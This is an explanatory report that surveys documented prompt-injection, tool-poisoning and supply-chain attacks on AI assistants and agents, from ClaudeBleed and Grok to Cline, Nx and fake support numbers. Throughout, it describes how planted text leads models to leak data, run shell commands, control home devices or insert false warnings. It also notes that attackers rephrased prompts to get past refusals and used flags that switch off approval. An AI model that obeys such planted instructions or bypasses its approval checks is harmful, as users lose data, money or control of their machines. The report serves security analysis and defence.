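Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that can read pages and take actions on sites where the user has logged in. In April, LayerX, a browser security company, found that any other extension could send it malicious instructions, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another company, Manifold Security, had found a gap in that fix.

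In Manifold's attack, a rogue extension creates a fake click on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's extension does not check whether a person made the click, so it opens whichever of nine tasks the attacker has chosen. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. By default, the user has to click an approval box before the task runs. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", it runs immediately.

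Anthropic wrote the prompt, and the attacker forges only the user's request to run it, so the model receives no text written by the attacker. LayerX described the earlier flaw as a confused deputy, which fits this one better than Manifold's classification, indirect prompt injection.

A malicious extension can already do some harm on its own, but browsers limit each extension to particular sites. An extension with access only to claude.ai could not read Gmail directly, whereas Claude for Chrome could read it on the attacker's behalf.

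The evidence for this flaw is better than for many others because The Hacker News checked the finder's claim itself. It downloaded the current version, examined all 90 JavaScript bundles and confirmed that the check on clicks was missing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the flaw, but it relies on Manifold's research and so adds little confirmation. The Hacker News explains how an attacker could start the task of reading someone's mail, but not how the contents would then reach the attacker. Its report is therefore stronger evidence of unauthorised access than of a complete disclosure.

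Manifold notified Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the earlier ClaudeBleed report covered the underlying problem. Manifold proposed a one-line fix, but Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July. In late August, GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported that the extension was generally available on all paid plans.

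Researchers at another company, Forever Security, then used a rogue extension to control AI features in five browser products, including the Claude extension. In Comet, Perplexity's browser, they could read files on the user's computer. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) states that these were demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild, and that the attacker's extension had to be running already.

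The Grok leak of August 2026 worked because Grok treats the output of its own tools as more trustworthy than text from a web page. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), by the security company's researcher Rony Utevsky, describes a web page that contains encrypted instructions, which ordinary filters can't read. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions with its tool for running code, so they reach the model as tool output. Grok then follows them and sends the user's data to the attacker's server, without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning. According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), a blog post about the research, the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and active chat history.

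Adversa told xAI, Grok's developer, about the leak in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. An outside account is useful because Adversa sells security services for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in alarming findings. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the same path and, citing Ars Technica, says Grok was still leaking data at the time of reporting. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, attributes the technique to the researchers.

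SC Media does not mention anyone outside Adversa reproducing the attack. Adversa withheld the working attack text, which protects users but makes its result harder to check. The claim is still plausible, because Grok was already on Willison's list for a leak in December 2024 and the new attack relies on the same three conditions. SC Media also mentions a similar attack that week that made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password, more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

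In the Alibaba Cloud case, the text came from a company whose service the user had chosen. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer, posting as ZengLeiPro, had been making ordinary queries through Alibaba's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some of the calls began to return a long block of English text instead of the normal answer. It asked the AI agent running the queries to send back:

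- the computer's login name, public IP address and the email address used for code changes;
- the agent's name and model, and the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools.

The developer had not supplied any of this text. To find out where it came from, they repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's identity. The replies came from Alibaba's domain, but only when a request carried the exact string that identified the official tool. This evidence came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce it, but Alibaba confirmed on 2 December that its service had returned the prompts.

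Alibaba called the prompts a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It said that a high rate of calls from an agent had triggered them, and that it would stop returning prompts as countermeasures. That explanation does not account for the developer also receiving the text after a single request. Nobody has reported an agent that complied, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any data.

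Alibaba's request looks like an attempted disclosure attack, even though the company could fairly argue that online services routinely collect technical details to detect fraud. A server learns the sender's IP address from any request, but it doesn't normally learn the user's login name or the instructions the user has given an agent, and Alibaba didn't need either to answer the developer's queries. It could have blocked the account or asked the customer directly, but it asked the customer's agent, in a reply the customer might never have read. Alibaba's motive may affect how much blame it deserves, but it didn't entitle the company to the information.

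### Demonstrations, accidents and real attacks

The reports on SpAIware, EchoLeak, Claude for Chrome and Grok describe demonstrations by researchers, and none identifies a victim. In the Alibaba case, the prompts reached at least one ordinary customer, so it was not a demonstration, but there is no known loss of data.

Real attackers target these systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes a search of 98,380 publicly available skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. The researchers who ran the search confirmed that 157 skills were malicious, some of them built to steal data, and attributed more than half of these to a single actor. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

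That is about 0.16% of the skills examined, but it is not the share of users who lost data, since one malicious skill might have had thousands of users and another none. The search could also have missed some malicious skills, because only those flagged by an initial scan were tested further. The search shows that people were publishing tools to compromise agents, but not how much they stole.

Accidents can expose many real users' data without an attacker. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, reported in November that a flaw in Grok Build, SpaceXSI's coding agent, had let data leak from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, blamed default options for the leak.

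### Why case reports cannot give a rate

One successful demonstration is enough to prove that a particular version of a product can leak private information, even if only one person has carried out the attack. If the finder traces the data step by step, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak, the report also shows which safeguards failed, so engineers know what to repair.

Such a result can go out of date quickly, though. A change in July 2024 stopped Rehberger's original SpAIware text from working, until he found a way around it. Adversa used a related technique to bypass the safety rules of Google's Gemini, and its success rate fell sharply over the summer of 2026, while the Grok attack continued to work. A report from June may therefore overstate the risk in December, or understate it if someone has since found a better attack.

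Case reports seldom include the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. The Grok case is a partial exception, because The AI Downside relays Adversa's estimate of roughly 40% success in about 20 attempts. If that means 8 successes in 20 independent attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 19% to 64%. This range applies only to Adversa's attack under its test conditions and does not measure how likely a Grok user is to come across a hostile page.

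Adding up case reports does not solve the problem. By September 2026, Willison had tagged 30 blog posts with "lethal-trifecta", but that number partly reflects what one writer noticed and chose to discuss. Researchers tend to examine popular products, and they are more likely to publish an attack that works than failed attempts. A product with many reported leaks may be less secure than its competitors, or more people may have tested it.

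The lack of known victims is hard to interpret because a victim of SpAIware or EchoLeak would have seen little or nothing to report. SpAIware could use an invisible image, and EchoLeak kept the hostile email out of Copilot's answer. A vendor might find traces in its logs, but only if it kept the right records and knew what to search for. The number of known victims is therefore a minimum, and the true number can't be estimated from the case reports.

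## Case reports: AI systems made to carry out an attacker's actions

An attacker may make an AI system call tools to delete files, install software or open a window in someone's home, using the same method that can leak a salary review.

### How text becomes an action

The software around a model carries out the model's tool requests with the user's permissions. If Maria's assistant sends a request to delete message 8, the software can check that it has a delete function and that the message exists, but not whether the instruction came from Maria or from a stranger's email.

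The damage depends first on what the function can access. A function that deletes mail can harm only the mailbox. Coding agents usually have a much broader tool, a *shell*, which runs any command the user could type. Through a shell, an attacker can do almost anything the user's account allows, such as reading files, installing programs or using saved passwords to get into other systems.

Many applications ask for approval before they run a tool, but developers often exempt commands that seem harmless because constant requests make an agent tiresome to use. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged that two of its coding tools could run commands such as "find" without confirmation. "Find" normally searches for files, but it can also start another program for each file it finds. Approval also protects people less when the requests are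 misleading or when people have stopped reading them.

The last factor is whether the user can undo the action. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, includes this in its scale of operational damage. The scale rates damage as minor if the user can easily reverse it, severe if reversing it takes significant effort, and critical if the user loses a capability altogether, such as control of an account.

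Reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. Nassi and colleagues rate opening a smart window as operationally minor, because the user can close it again, but as severe for safety, because a burglar might climb in first. Similarly, a programmer can make an exposed code repository private again but can't recall copies that others have already made.

### Demonstrations by researchers

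In 2023, ChatGPT users could install plugins that connected it to other services. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, a standard way to let one service act on a person's account with another, according to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*. A hostile web page could make Chat with Code, a plugin that could act as the user, create GitHub repositories, steal private code and make private repositories public.

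The attack resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In that older attack, the attacker can usually change things on the other site but can't read the reply. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that ChatGPT could read the reply and had several ways to send it elsewhere. The planted text also told ChatGPT not to ask for confirmation and to finish by listing the repositories it had changed, so the result was not hidden.

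OpenAI removed Chat with Code and later dropped plugins altogether. In their replacement, a developer can mark an action as consequential, and ChatGPT then asks the user before taking it. Rehberger, who carried out the demonstration, thinks the replacement is vulnerable to the same problem. The protection depends on each developer recognising which actions need it.

Claude's computer-use feature let it operate a whole computer, so Rehberger's 2024 attack on it needed no plugin. The attack used a web page with instructions, in ordinary words, to download and launch a support tool. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* reports that Claude did not find the downloaded file at first, so it ran a command to search for it, made the file executable, and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which could then control the machine.

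The web page had not mentioned searching for the file or changing its permissions. An attacker who hijacks a capable agent therefore doesn't need to know how the victim's computer is set up, because the agent works out the missing steps as it would for any other task.

The program was Sliver, a legitimate security-testing tool that criminals also use, according to TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable*. TechRadar adds that the feature was still in beta and that Anthropic had advised users to keep it away from sensitive data. That advice was reasonable for an experiment, but it is hard to follow when people want an agent to work on their real files. Other agents were vulnerable too. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that the same planted text later took over a different agent, and its *Jules Zombie Agent* describes a similar takeover of Google's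 coding agent in May 2025.

Nassi and colleagues showed that planted text could also affect physical objects. In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans the task and passes parts of it to agents that handle the calendar, email or home devices. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, and it sees each agent's output but not the rest of that agent's context. These rules are meant to keep an attack on one agent from spreading to the others.

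The researchers got around the rules by putting their instructions in the calendar agent's output. They sent an invitation with the instructions in its title, and the calendar agent returned that title when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then use the home agent. The orchestrator was allowed to start that agent, so when the user replied, the home agent switched on the boiler, turned on the lights or opened the windows. Other invitations made Gemini delete a calendar event or, on Android phones, start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video to the attacker.

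The attacker had to know the victim's email address, and the victim's settings had to let the invitation into the calendar. Google offers a stricter setting that accepts invitations only from known senders, but it would not stop a colleague or a former partner. The victim also had to own a suitable device connected to Gemini.

To rate how likely such attacks were, Nassi and colleagues scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average. Most of the attacks scored 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for how little the user had to do:

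(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

The paper classes scores of 2.4 or higher as "very likely". With its proposed defences, the average falls to about 1.2, or "unlikely". These scores measure how easy an attack would be. They do not estimate how many people will be attacked, which also depends on whether anyone has a motive to do it.

The researchers ran all the tests on their own accounts and reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before publication, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software to detect planted instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, which is hard to reconcile with videos of a working service turning on a boiler. The paper's count of 14 demonstrated attacks is somewhat high, because it relies on someone else's earlier blog post for disinformation, and the self-spreading email attack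 extends another demonstration that the researchers describe but did not release.

### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt that failed to run

In July 2025, an attacker got destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub access token in the project's build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, without needing to fool a model, and the next release automatically included the code.

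According to McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, the code was meant to make the assistant delete data from customers' computers. Amazon published the affected version, 1.84.0, on 17 July and learned of the problem from security researchers on 23 July, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Anyone who installed or updated the extension during those six days could therefore have received that version.

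AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customers lost data. According to SC Media, the attacker told reporters that the wiper was deliberately defective and meant as a warning, to see whether Amazon would admit its poor security. Both accounts could be true, since the attacker may have introduced the syntax error on purpose. Either way, the instructions never took effect, so the incident doesn't show whether the assistant would have obeyed them.

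Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It first said only that someone had "attempted" a change. In an updated bulletin, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0. The attack failed because of an error in the attacker's code, whereas "attempted" suggests that Amazon stopped it before it reached customers.

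### Cline: an unwanted program on developers' computers

Cline is a popular open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went straight into the context of the model, which could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw that month and later described it in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan.

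The sorting agent could read Cline's code and write replies to bug reports, but it did not have permission to release software. An attacker could still get that permission indirectly:

1. A bug report's title asks the model to install a software package before it continues. The package contains a script that runs during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
2. The script fills a storage area, or cache, that Cline's automated jobs on GitHub share. Once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the oldest entries to make room.
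3. The script puts altered files in the place of the deleted ones.
4. That night, the job that builds Cline's test releases loads the altered files, which run and steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and the model installed the package every time. The remaining steps were ordinary computer intrusion. They worked because the credentials for test releases could also publish the main product, and because the maintainers had limited what the agent could do on GitHub without considering what else it could reach through its shell.

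Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to get a response. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February, someone claiming to hold working credentials emailed Khan, who passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked everything. But its *Post-mortem* says Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which programmers install packages. The exposed token still worked, although npm's management page showed no active tokens.

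On 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected could be well below that. Microsoft did see a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

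Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate and harmless, and says the attacker took no user data. That seems a fair description of the damage, but the attacker could have chosen any program. Afterwards, Cline stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and said that any future automation of this kind would have no shell access.

The attack probably began with a planted bug report. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, and calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but did not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside reconstruction, concludes that the attacker came across Khan's test material during the private disclosure and used it against the sorting agent. If that is correct, Cline is a rare case in which text planted for a model to read led to unwanted software on strangers'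 computers.

### Nx: malware that used its victims' AI tools

The most harmful of these attacks began without AI and targeted Nx, a set of tools for building software that is installed about six million times a week. One of Nx's automated jobs on GitHub checked the titles of proposed code changes by inserting them into a shell command. In August 2025, an attacker submitted a change whose title contained commands, and the shell ran them. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, how the attacker used this access to steal Nx's npm token and publish infected packages for four hours.

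In both the Cline and Nx attacks, a title written by a stranger reached a program that could run commands. Nx's flaw can be fixed completely, as SQL injection can, because programmers can pass the title to the shell as data. Cline's maintainers had no such fix for a model, so they removed the agent.

The Nx attack used AI tools already installed on victims' computers. When someone installed an infected package, a script collected passwords and access tokens. It also checked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q and, if it found any, ran them with a prompt to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

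Each of these AI tools normally requires the user's approval before it does anything risky, but each has a setting that disables the approval prompts, and the script used it. An approval prompt does not protect against a program that already runs as the user and can choose how to start the agent.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives the best figures. It was published by Wiz, a cloud security company that collected data on more than a thousand of the cases. The attack exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. The attacker then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In a third wave, the attacker used two compromised users' accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

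The AI tools contributed little to the attack. About half the victims had one installed, and many of these tools failed because of missing credit, expired logins or other settings problems. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Default limits on which folders Gemini could open blocked a similar share of its attempts. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The attacker kept rewording the request during the attack, and a version that presented the search as authorised security testing prompted refusals.

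The AI search succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found under 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files the search produced, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole attack. If those counts are comparable, the AI tools accounted for less than 5% of the stolen secrets, and a few lines of conventional code collected the rest. The Nx attack is strong evidence that criminals will use AI tools they find on a victim's machine, but weaker evidence that the tools made this attack worse. Better models could make such searches more effective, since most of the failures came from refusals, settings and poor searches.

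The attack was also hard to undo. npm removed the infected packages and GitHub took down the public repositories, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the first repositories. That figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted over 50 major organisations, most of which had not known they were affected. Nx now requires a person to approve each release and, like Cline, no longer publishes with stored tokens.

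### Planted content and compromised software

The attacks in these cases reached their victims by two routes. In the plugin, computer-use and Gemini demonstrations, the hostile text was in content that the assistant read while working. In the other three cases, it was in software that the victim installed, a route security engineers call the *supply chain*.

| Case | How the attacker got in | Access the attacker used | Known effect |
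|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with Code, 2023 | Web page | The user's GitHub account | Demonstration |
| Claude computer use, 2024 | Web page | A whole computer | Demonstration |
| Gemini, 2025 | Calendar invitation | Home devices and phone apps | Demonstration |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Build token with excessive permissions | The extension's access to a programmer's computer | Code shipped to customers but did not run |
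| Cline, 2026 | Probably the title of a bug report | A shell, then a publishing token | About 4,000 downloads of a package that installed an unwanted program |
| Nx, 2025 | Title of a proposed code change | A publishing token, then each victim's computer | Secrets exposed for over 1,700 users |

An attacker can easily plant content, for example by sending a calendar invitation to anyone whose address they know, and sending it to a thousand more people takes little extra work. But each attempt works only if the victim's assistant reads the text, the model follows it and the right tool is available. Compromising the supply chain is harder at the start, because the attacker has to steal a credential or persuade people to install something. After that, the attacker's code runs on every machine that installs the update, usually with all the user's permissions and without needing a model to follow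 instructions.

All the harm to outsiders listed in the table came through the supply chain, perhaps partly because such attacks are easier to discover. An infected package is a public file that investigators can compare with the previous version, and a registry counts its downloads. A calendar invitation that makes one person's assistant delete an appointment leaves evidence only in that person's account, where nobody may ever look. The table is therefore evidence that supply-chain attacks have done more known harm, but not that attacks through content are rare.

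Some attacks combine the two routes by putting planted text inside an installed tool. Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Each tool server sends the assistant descriptions of its tools, which the assistant's software puts into the model's context. In *tool poisoning*, whoever runs the server hides instructions in a description. The model may then read a private file or call a different tool, even though the poisoned tool's code does nothing suspicious.

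*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how seven widely used applications handle such descriptions. Five did not check the descriptions for hidden instructions before giving them to the model. All but one ran the same model, yet they differed in how well they resisted the attacks, so the surrounding software matters. Huang and colleagues also say that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't establish that because it barely varied the model.

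Hasan and colleagues found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of the 1,899 open-source MCP servers they studied, according to Huang and colleagues. This is far higher than the 0.16% of agent skills that other researchers confirmed as malicious, but such signs in a server's code or description do not prove that its author meant harm.

An attacker can also exploit the software around a model without influencing the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed in June that opening a hostile project in an editor with Amazon Q could run commands from the project's configuration files. An attacker might send a job applicant such a project as a fake coding test, SC Media reports, and the commands could steal the applicant's cloud credentials. AWS says the user first had to tell the editor to trust the project, which a job applicant would have good reason to do. AWS released a fix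 on 12 May, about three weeks after learning of the flaw, and most users received it automatically. Training the model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped, because the commands did not pass through it.

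## Case reports: AI systems used to mislead their users and operators

An attacker needs less from an AI system to mislead someone than to steal data or run commands, because the system only has to produce an answer that a person reads. That person may be a user, such as Maria reading her morning summary, or an operator, such as an employer who uses a model to score job applications.

### Four routes to a false belief

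The most direct way to mislead a system's users or operators is to plant an instruction in something the system reads, telling it to change its answer. The instruction can change what the system says about the document containing it, or about other material in the context, such as the supplier's email in Maria's inbox.

An attacker can also put false statements where the system will look for information, without including any instructions. On the public web, publishing a page on a question that few other pages answer may be enough. Inside an organisation, the attacker first has to get a document into the collection that the assistant searches, which may be possible through file sharing. HiddenLayer, a security company, demonstrated that shared documents could poison the material Gemini retrieves from Google Drive.

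With poisoned memory, weeks can pass between the attack and its effect. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a chief financial officer who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button contains a hidden instruction that makes the assistant remember a certain cloud provider as the best. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to compare providers, and the company signs a contract worth millions. The provider is fictional, but Microsoft says the practice is real.

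The last route is omission. An attacker may want the assistant to leave a fraud warning out of a summary, or not to summarise a message at all. Rehberger got Copilot to refuse to summarise an email, and showed something similar with Apple's email summaries. Readers can see a refusal, but if an otherwise accurate summary leaves out one point, they have no false statement to question and little reason to open the original.

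Saving a false memory is an unwanted action, but otherwise these routes need only the permissions the assistant normally uses. A changed summary therefore passes an access check, and the log of tool calls looks normal. Comparing the full answer with the messages would expose the change, unless the attacker had put a false document in the collection, because the answer would then match its source.

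### Three levels of proof

A case report may establish that a system said something false, that someone believed it, or that someone was harmed. A screenshot of the answer is enough to show what the system said. Showing that someone believed it requires evidence about that person, such as their own account or something they did because of the answer. Showing harm requires evidence of a loss, such as money or a stolen password.

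An attack that succeeds at one level may fail at the next. A user may notice that a warning looks odd, or believe it but still check before paying. Researchers who play both attacker and user can prove only that the system made the false statement, because they already know it is false. Testing whether people in general believe such statements requires experiments with participants. Most published cases demonstrate only the first level.

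### Hidden instructions in documents, email and web pages

In 2023, Google added AI features to Google Docs, including one that summarises a document. Embrace The Red's *Google Docs AI Features* describes a test in which Rehberger hid an instruction in a document. The user got a fake error message about malware, with a phone number to call for help, instead of a summary. Rehberger reported the problem in June 2023, and Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

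*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that adds a false warning to the end of Gemini's email summaries. The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an instruction in white or zero-size text, presented as if it came from an administrator. The recipient sees only the ordinary message, but when they ask for a summary, Gemini also receives the hidden text. It then summarizes the email and adds a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, with a number to call. Leaving the real summary in place avoids the suspicion that a missing one might raise in a careful reader.

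The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. An outside researcher submitted the attack to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI, which rated the attack's social impact as moderate because the user still has to act on the warning. According to Tom's Guide, Google said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild. This is weak reassurance, because Google would have had to search the text of the summaries to find such evidence.

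In early 2026, the security company Permiso tried similar emails on Microsoft's Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* found that the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook detected an obvious injection and refused, but it behaved less predictably when the email was longer and more natural. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary followed by the attacker's text. A user who gets a refusal in Outlook may well try Teams next, without knowing that the protection there is weaker.

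Permiso argues that people who would distrust a warning in an email may trust the same words in a Copilot summary. This is plausible, but Permiso did not test it on users. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour, finished rolling out fixes in March and listed the flaw in the public register of software vulnerabilities. That was a stronger response than Google's in 2023, but it does not show how Microsoft would have treated a false warning alone, because Permiso had also found that Copilot searched for recent Teams messages and put information from them into the attacker's link. A user who clicked the link could have disclosed that information.

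Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, applied the method to web pages. The researchers added text to the end of a page that set the layout of any summary, with the normal summary first and an account notice after it. They opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT produced an accurate summary, then a notice that someone had added a new device to the account, with a working link. Nothing marked the link as coming from the page. The attack succeeded on a GitHub project page and on a page the researchers hosted themselves, so it did not depend on anything specific to GitHub.

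In another version, the answer displayed a QR code for the user to scan with a phone. The address behind the code never appeared as text on the computer, where the browser or a password manager might have checked it. Loading the image also disclosed the user's IP address and the time of the answer to the attacker's server.

OpenAI could not reproduce Permiso's first report. It classified a more detailed version as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The researchers acted as the user throughout, so ChatGPhish, like the Docs, Gemini and Copilot cases, shows only the system's output.

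These attacks often try to move the victim away from software that might protect them. A phone number leads to a call, which email filters can't check, and a QR code moves the victim to another device. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, Gemini displayed a link that connected the user to the scammer through Google Meet, a video-calling service. A person can then take over the persuasion and answer the victim's doubts as they come up.

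### Instructions for a chosen reader

Copilot's context can include the user's name, job title and manager. An attacker can use these details to give different readers different answers. In Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, Rehberger tested this with an email containing a biography of Albert Einstein and separate instructions for three named recipients. All three joined a video call and asked Copilot about the email:

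- For Rehberger, Copilot displayed a greeting from "Copirate", a name the email had supplied.
- The second recipient got a message denying access to the email.
- The third got a summary that placed the University of Washington in Zurich, because the instruction had substituted it for the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology.

The third result is the most useful to an attacker because it puts a single false detail in a real summary. Replacing a university in a biography is harmless, but the same method could replace an account number in an invoice. The test involved one email and three people who knew what was happening, so it shows that the selection can work but not how reliably.

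Targeting also makes an attack harder to investigate. If Maria reports a strange summary, a colleague in the IT department may open the same email and get an accurate one. To find the cause, the colleague would have to use Maria's account or search the email for instructions, which the attacker could have hidden. Microsoft told Rehberger that the issue did not need immediate servicing. Embrace The Red points out that Copilot's general notice about incorrect content probably does not alert users that an attacker may control the answer.

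### Claims planted on the web

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether chatbots would repeat an invented claim from a single web page. Germain published a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with Germain in first place, and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied the page almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, at least at first.

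Germain had also published a second invention, a ranking of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched Google for it while interviewing Germain and got an AI-written answer naming the imaginary officers. This provided an independent check, although Pierre-Louis knew the ranking was false.

Germain had chosen an easy target, since hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists and there was no competing answer online. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with a similar article but failed. Germain attributes this to the BBC story and several blog posts, which had by then repeated the original claim. If this is right, the articles calling the claim false helped keep it in the AI answers. Gizmodo later found that Google no longer named Germain as a champion, and that ChatGPT called the claim fake when pressed.

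Companies have better reasons to try this. Gizmodo relays Germain's finding that an AI answer falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came directly from press releases promoting the firms that ranked highly. These cases involve real products, but they show only what the systems said, not whether anyone relied on the answers. Researchers disagree about whether Russian propaganda sites have influenced chatbots in this way.

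Google treats a false page as spam if its aim is to manipulate the AI answers in Google's search engine, even though publishing the page on one's own website breaks no access rule. According to PPC Land (2026), Google introduced this wording on 15 May 2026, and it clarified existing rules without adding new ones. Google can exclude such a page from its results, as it would a page that tried to manipulate ordinary search rankings.

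### Fake customer-service numbers

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number to book a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. According to The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he called a number highlighted in an AI Overview, the AI-written answer that appears with some search results. The person who answered knew the shuttles' cost and stops, and explained the fees persuasively. Rivlin gave his credit card details and agreed to pay $768. Two fraudulent charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card, and the charges were reversed.

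This case reaches all three levels, although the financial loss was temporary. The evidence that Rivlin believed the answer is strong, because few people would give card details to a company they thought was fake. The evidence of what the AI Overview displayed comes partly from Rivlin's account, but the reporter and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines.

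The AI Overview's contribution is harder to judge. Scammers were planting fake support numbers in ordinary search results long before AI Overviews existed, so Rivlin might have found the same number without one. The impostor on the phone also did much of the persuading. An AI Overview may make a number look more official by presenting it as the answer, but we can't tell from one case how many people would otherwise have kept looking.

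Incident databases can omit such details. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* describes the loss as $768 in fraudulent charges and leaves out the reversal. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an AI-generated entry dated three days later, refers to several victims without naming them. The OECD entry may draw on the same news coverage, so treating the two entries as separate incidents could count Rivlin twice.

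Two security companies have described how such numbers get into AI answers. Aurascape found them on hacked government and university websites, and in blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. ZeroFox found PDF files on government and university sites, pages written as questions, and matching text on forums such as Goodreads. A system that searches several of these sites finds the same number on each, so the sites appear to confirm one another even though one scammer planted the number on all of them. Aurascape believes the campaign it uncovered in December 2025 was the first real one to do this with airline numbers, but The Washington Post had described much the same technique for cruise lines in August of that year.

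The problem continued in 2026. In September, *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported that travellers had lost thousands of dollars to fake phone numbers that Google displayed.

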